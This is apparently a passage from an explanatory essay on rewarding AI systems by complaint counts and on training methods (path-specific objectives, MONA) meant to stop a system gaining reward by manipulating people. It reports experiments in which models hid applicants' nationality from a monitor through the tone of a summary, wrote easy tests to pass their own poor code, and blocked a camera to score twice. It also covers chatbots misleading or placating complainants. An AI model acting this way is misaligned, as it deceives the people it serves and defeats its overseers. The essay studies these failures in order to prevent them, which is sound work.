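An agency can keep the system it is scoring out of the complaints process. A separate team or an outside body would tell people about their right to appeal, run the form and answer their questions. The system could then not lengthen the form or talk people like Ben out of an appeal they have started.

A separate team costs money because it needs access to the files and time to understand them. People like Ana, who only need someone to point to the savings limit, may wait longer for an answer. If managers reward the separate team for closing cases quickly, it too has a reason to discourage people from complaining.

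Separation does little about what happens before a complaint. The system still makes the decision, so it can give people who are likely to complain what they want. If it also writes the letter, it can leave out the detail that would reveal an error.

A training method called decoupled approval applies a similar idea to rewards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes it as rewarding a system for a different action from the one it took. For example, the chatbot might send Ben one reply while a reviewer scores another it could have sent instead. The chatbot cannot raise its score by sending Ben a reply that changes what he believes. But the reviewer still has to read the unsent reply and could be misled by it.

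### Rewarding repaired errors

An agency could give a reward for each error that someone finds, confirms and repairs, rather than for a low complaint count. Justified complaints would then be welcome, and nobody would gain by making them harder to file.

Rewarding repairs could encourage the agency to make errors so that it can repair them. Rewarding the share of errors repaired has the same problem. Suppose the agency repairs 500 of its 5,000 errors, or 10%. If it makes another 1,000 that are easy to find and repairs them all, the share rises to 25%.

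A better scheme penalizes a repaired error, but less than an unrepaired one. For instance, the agency could deduct 10 points from a system for each error and give back 7 when the system repairs it. A system that made an error just to repair it would then lose 3 points.

This scheme needs random audits. Without them, the agency deducts no points for errors it doesn't know about, so hiding an error loses nothing while admitting it loses 3 points. If auditors check 1% of decisions, each unrepaired error they find can count as 100 errors and lose 1,000 points, so hiding an error loses more points on average than admitting it.

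Paying outsiders to find errors can also attract poor reports. Companies that offer rewards for reporting software flaws have received large numbers of them, written by language models, according to the Ukrainian news article *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026). Paying only for confirmed errors limits spending on rewards, but someone still has to read the false reports.

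### Fields that welcome reports

The aviation industry has long treated reports of mistakes as useful information. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, started a reporting programme in 1975. The following year it had NASA take over the reports, because people are more willing to confide in a body that cannot punish them.

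NASA collects aviation safety reports and removes names before sharing them. The FAA normally waives fines and licence suspensions for people who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it to NASA within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. People can therefore report mistakes to an agency separate from the one that penalises them, and the waiver gives them a reason to do so. NASA warns that the number of reports does not show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

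Hospitals provide some evidence that more reports can be a good sign. In a 1996 study of eight units, the management scholar Amy Edmondson found higher recorded rates of drug errors in better-led units, the opposite of what she had expected. A researcher who did not know the results observed the units and found that staff talked about mistakes much more openly in some than in others. The better-led units had probably recorded a larger share of their errors rather than made more.

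England's health service has likewise told hospitals that a high reporting rate usually reflects a good safety culture. Howell and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, found that English hospitals that reported more faced fewer legal claims, but they found no significant link between reporting rates and death rates. A high count is therefore not proof of safety either, and a hospital rewarded for it could report more trivial incidents.

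These systems rely mostly on staff, who often know when something has gone wrong. A benefits applicant may not know, and protecting people who complain will not help those who never noticed an error. Staff are more like an AI system that can report its own mistakes. A developer who penalises the report as well as the mistake may teach the system to disclose less, as happened when Google accidentally penalised written reasoning.

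### Rewards that ignore changes in people

Developers can also change how training gives credit for a fall in complaints. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt define a "delicate" state as a part of the world that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. A person's political beliefs are one example, and a complainant's judgement could be another.

A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through a delicate state, which here is the person's state of mind. Suppose U(a, Z) is the reward when the system takes action a and the person's state of mind is Z. Ordinary training uses the reward U(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ is the state of mind that the action produces. The path-specific version uses U(a, Z₀), where Z₀ is the state of mind the person would have had after some default action, such as sending a plain letter.

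In a hypothetical case, Ben has a 40% chance of complaining after a plain letter and a 10% chance after a misleading explanation. Correcting the refusal would remove any reason to complain. The agency subtracts one point for each percentage point of the chance of a complaint, and 15 points for the staff time a correction takes.

| Action | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| Send a plain letter | −40 | −40 |
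| Mislead Ben | −10 | −40 |
| Correct the refusal | −15 | −15 |

Ordinary training favours misleading Ben, but under the path-specific reward misleading him earns nothing extra, so the system does better by correcting the refusal. However, a truthful explanation that persuades Ana to drop her hopeless appeal also earns nothing extra, so the agency would have to reward clear explanations separately.

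Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss of reward with a simple simulation. A system tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The system earns 1 point for taking the long path, or 10 for pushing the person into a river and taking the short one. A system trained in the ordinary way pushes the person, while one trained with the path-specific version takes the long path and gives up 9 points.

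If the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific system will use the short path. Similarly, a chatbot trained this way might have no incentive to make Ben gullible, but it could still take advantage of him if he was already gullible.

The second test simulated a service that recommends articles. Users became more interested in whatever the service showed them, so a system trained in the ordinary way could benefit from making their tastes more predictable. The path-specific version slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of its recommendations. But their tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random.

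A path-specific reward removes the system's incentive to change people, but it does not prevent change. For example, it will not help if people stop checking their letters because the system is usually right. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if unintended side effects are unlikely to be harmful, which they consider hard to prove.

The agency also has to estimate how often wronged people would complain if the chatbot had not influenced them. It could send plain letters to a random group, use an audit to identify who was wronged, and measure how often those people complain. But people in that group may already have spent years dealing with the chatbot. If they have become less critical, the estimate will be too low, and the agency will understate how many complaints each error should cause.

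### Rewards that stop at the next step

Sebastian Farquhar also worked on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method aimed at plans that are rewarded later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on language models and in a simple simulation.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive after later actions, so training on yearly complaint totals could reinforce the chatbot's false claim that a senior expert had checked every case.

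MONA instead chooses each action to maximise

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be. The overseer can look far ahead, but must not base approval on what actually happens afterwards. Later falls in complaints therefore give the chatbot no credit for the false claim. The overseer does not have to realise that the claim would weaken people's judgement, as long as it does not look like a good step.

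In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove each applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but described the same finances as concerning when the applicant was English. The monitor rarely flagged this. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

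The monitor's penalty apparently didn't teach the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still used the hidden signals. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training.

In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which is similar to letting a system design the complaint form on which it will be judged. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor programs passed. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, according to tests it had not written.

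### What MONA gives up

Using MONA means giving up strategies whose value the overseer cannot see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that at first looked like a blunder. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. An agency using MONA might similarly miss an unusual way of preventing errors whose benefits only become clear over time. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks were still too limited to justify its drawbacks.

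MONA also does not help with misconduct that is rewarded within a single step. A chatbot can flatter a user for an immediate thumbs-up, or convince Ben in one reply, without a long plan. The system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, too.

This conflicts with the hindsight method described above. Showing evaluators what happened next can expose a false booking confirmation, which is a single-step problem. But when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the simulated outcome of each loan decision, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. They recommend judging steps before their outcomes are known and handling single-step deception by other means. For a complaints system, this would mean not telling the overseer whether Ben later complained.

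*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up study, examined what happens when the overseer is imperfect. It used a small simulation in which a system is supposed to push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time. With MONA and ideal approval, the system never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

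Heath then replaced the ideal approval with the predictions of a trained model. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Because it mostly failed to do anything useful, the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath also used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and longer training might improve the system or bring the cheating back.

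### Using complaints only to find faults

A stricter rule would keep complaints out of the reward. Staff would investigate each complaint, repair any error and look for its cause, but a complaint would never lower the system's reward. Training could then no longer favour making complaints harder to file, placating users, hiding errors or talking people out of complaining merely because these reduce complaints.

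The main drawback of banning predicted user reactions as a reward is the loss of a large supply of information about what people want. Complaints and ratings cover matters with no correct answer, such as whether a reply was rude, and they reveal errors that models miss. Ratings are also scarce. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), users gave a "Love" reaction to only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. A developer who trains a model to predict such reactions can score every answer. Meta later used predicted reactions only as one of several scores for choosing training examples, which is a compromise, though it still gives flattering answers some advantage.

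An agency could keep complaints more informative by using them to find correct answers. If a complaint leads reviewers to conclude that Ben qualified, the agency can use his file as a training example with the answer "approve". The system then learns from the reviewers' finding and is not rewarded for a lack of complaints.

But these examples come only from people who complained. In the earlier example of error-shifting, people with advisers made 400 of the 450 justified complaints, though they suffered only half of the wrongful refusals. Training on those 450 cases would mostly fix problems that affect people with advisers. The agency should therefore add corrected cases from random audits to the training data.

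The rule is also easy to break by accident. Managers may test two versions of the software and keep the one that draws fewer complaints. Complaints are not part of the training reward, but the managers are still selecting for a low count. To follow the rule, they would have to choose between versions by audited accuracy.

### AI help for complainants

AI can also help people who complain. A chatbot acting on Ben's behalf could read the refusal letter, find the rule that only half of his earnings count, and draft an appeal. This would counter friction and concealment, and give him a second opinion if the agency's chatbot discouraged him from appealing.

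There is good evidence that AI help can improve complainants' results. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about financial companies between 2015 and 2024. They estimated that using a language model raised the chance of relief, such as a refund, by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

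People who used AI tended to be those who would otherwise have done worse, so simply comparing complaints with and without AI would understate its benefit. The researchers corrected for this with an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affects whether people use AI but should not otherwise affect whether they get relief. Their estimate depends on that assumption. They also ran three online experiments with 1,010 people in total to test why AI helped.

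The complaint records do not show who used AI. An earlier version of *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2023) relied on an AI detection tool, which can misclassify individual texts.

A higher rate of relief for complaints written with AI does not necessarily mean that the outcomes are more accurate. AI may have helped people with good cases explain them or people with weak cases sound convincing. A company might also settle a well-written complaint because it looks like the start of a lawsuit. To tell these explanations apart, independent reviewers would have to establish the facts of each case without seeing how the complaint was worded.

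### When reviewers cannot keep up

AI makes complaining easier for people with weak cases too. In the worked example, half of the people who notice an error and think it worth contesting file a complaint. Suppose AI help raises that share to 80%, and the rate of unjustified complaints from 0.2% to 1%. The agency now gets 800 justified and 950 unjustified complaints, or 1,750 in total. If it still has time to review only 690, and picks them at random, it will correct about 315 errors instead of 500.

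With a fixed number of reviewers, AI help corrects more errors only if justified complaints grow by a larger proportion than unjustified ones. Otherwise the agency has to review more complaints or find a good way to choose which ones to review first.

Many public bodies report this kind of pressure. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in requests. Requests had become more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some submissions there exceeded 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues saw no evidence that these claimants had become more likely to win.

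The cases cannot show how much of the increase AI caused, because the researchers included only surges that someone had attributed to it, and some began before ChatGPT came out. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British bodies that investigate complaints. The general trend was upward, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed the role of AI.

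The length of complaints may be a bigger problem than their number. 凤凰网's *AI几分钟生成投诉信件，英国公共机构陷入“AI堵塞”核查困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of Guardian reporting, cites an organisation of local government lawyers as saying that most complaints to British councils have become ten times longer. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees such requests, reports in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026) that some misquote the law.

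### New friction and other responses

Some organisations have responded by making complaints harder to send. Governments made it harder to submit in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Japanese authorities blocked certain internet addresses from submitting to a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests. Some British bodies have set word limits or required a fixed template.

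These measures deter quite different people. A fee stops people who cannot afford it, however good their case. Schmitz and colleagues warn that friction tends to exclude poorer and less digitally skilled people, and may not stop someone who wants to flood a service. A word limit saves reviewers time, but it may be harder on someone who struggles to be brief and writes without AI, since a chatbot can easily shorten a letter. A limit of one open appeal per decision would probably do less harm, since a wronged person seldom needs two.

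In Britain, Wiltshire Council is considering AI that would summarise long emails and draft first replies, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports. This could let reviewers handle many more complaints, but it would also put an AI system between the complainant and the reviewer. If the same system made the original decision, or if managers score the system on how many complaints need further work, its summary could leave out the sentence that shows the error. The agency would need to keep the summarising tool separate from the system under review and check a random sample of summaries against the full letters.

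mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) suggests encouraging clear, accurate and concise submissions, and being open about how an organisation chooses between them when it cannot deal with them all. The civic technology charity gives the example of the British Academy, which selects partly at random from applications above a certain score.

Choosing complaints to review by lottery would also let an agency estimate how many are justified. If the agency in the example reviewed a random 690 of its 1,750 complaints, it would find that about 46% were justified, give or take 3 percentage points, and could infer that about 800 were justified in total. It could not infer this from the 690 best-written complaints. But about 485 people with justified complaints would still be waiting, so urgent cases, such as a refused cancer scan, should be reviewed regardless of the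 lottery.
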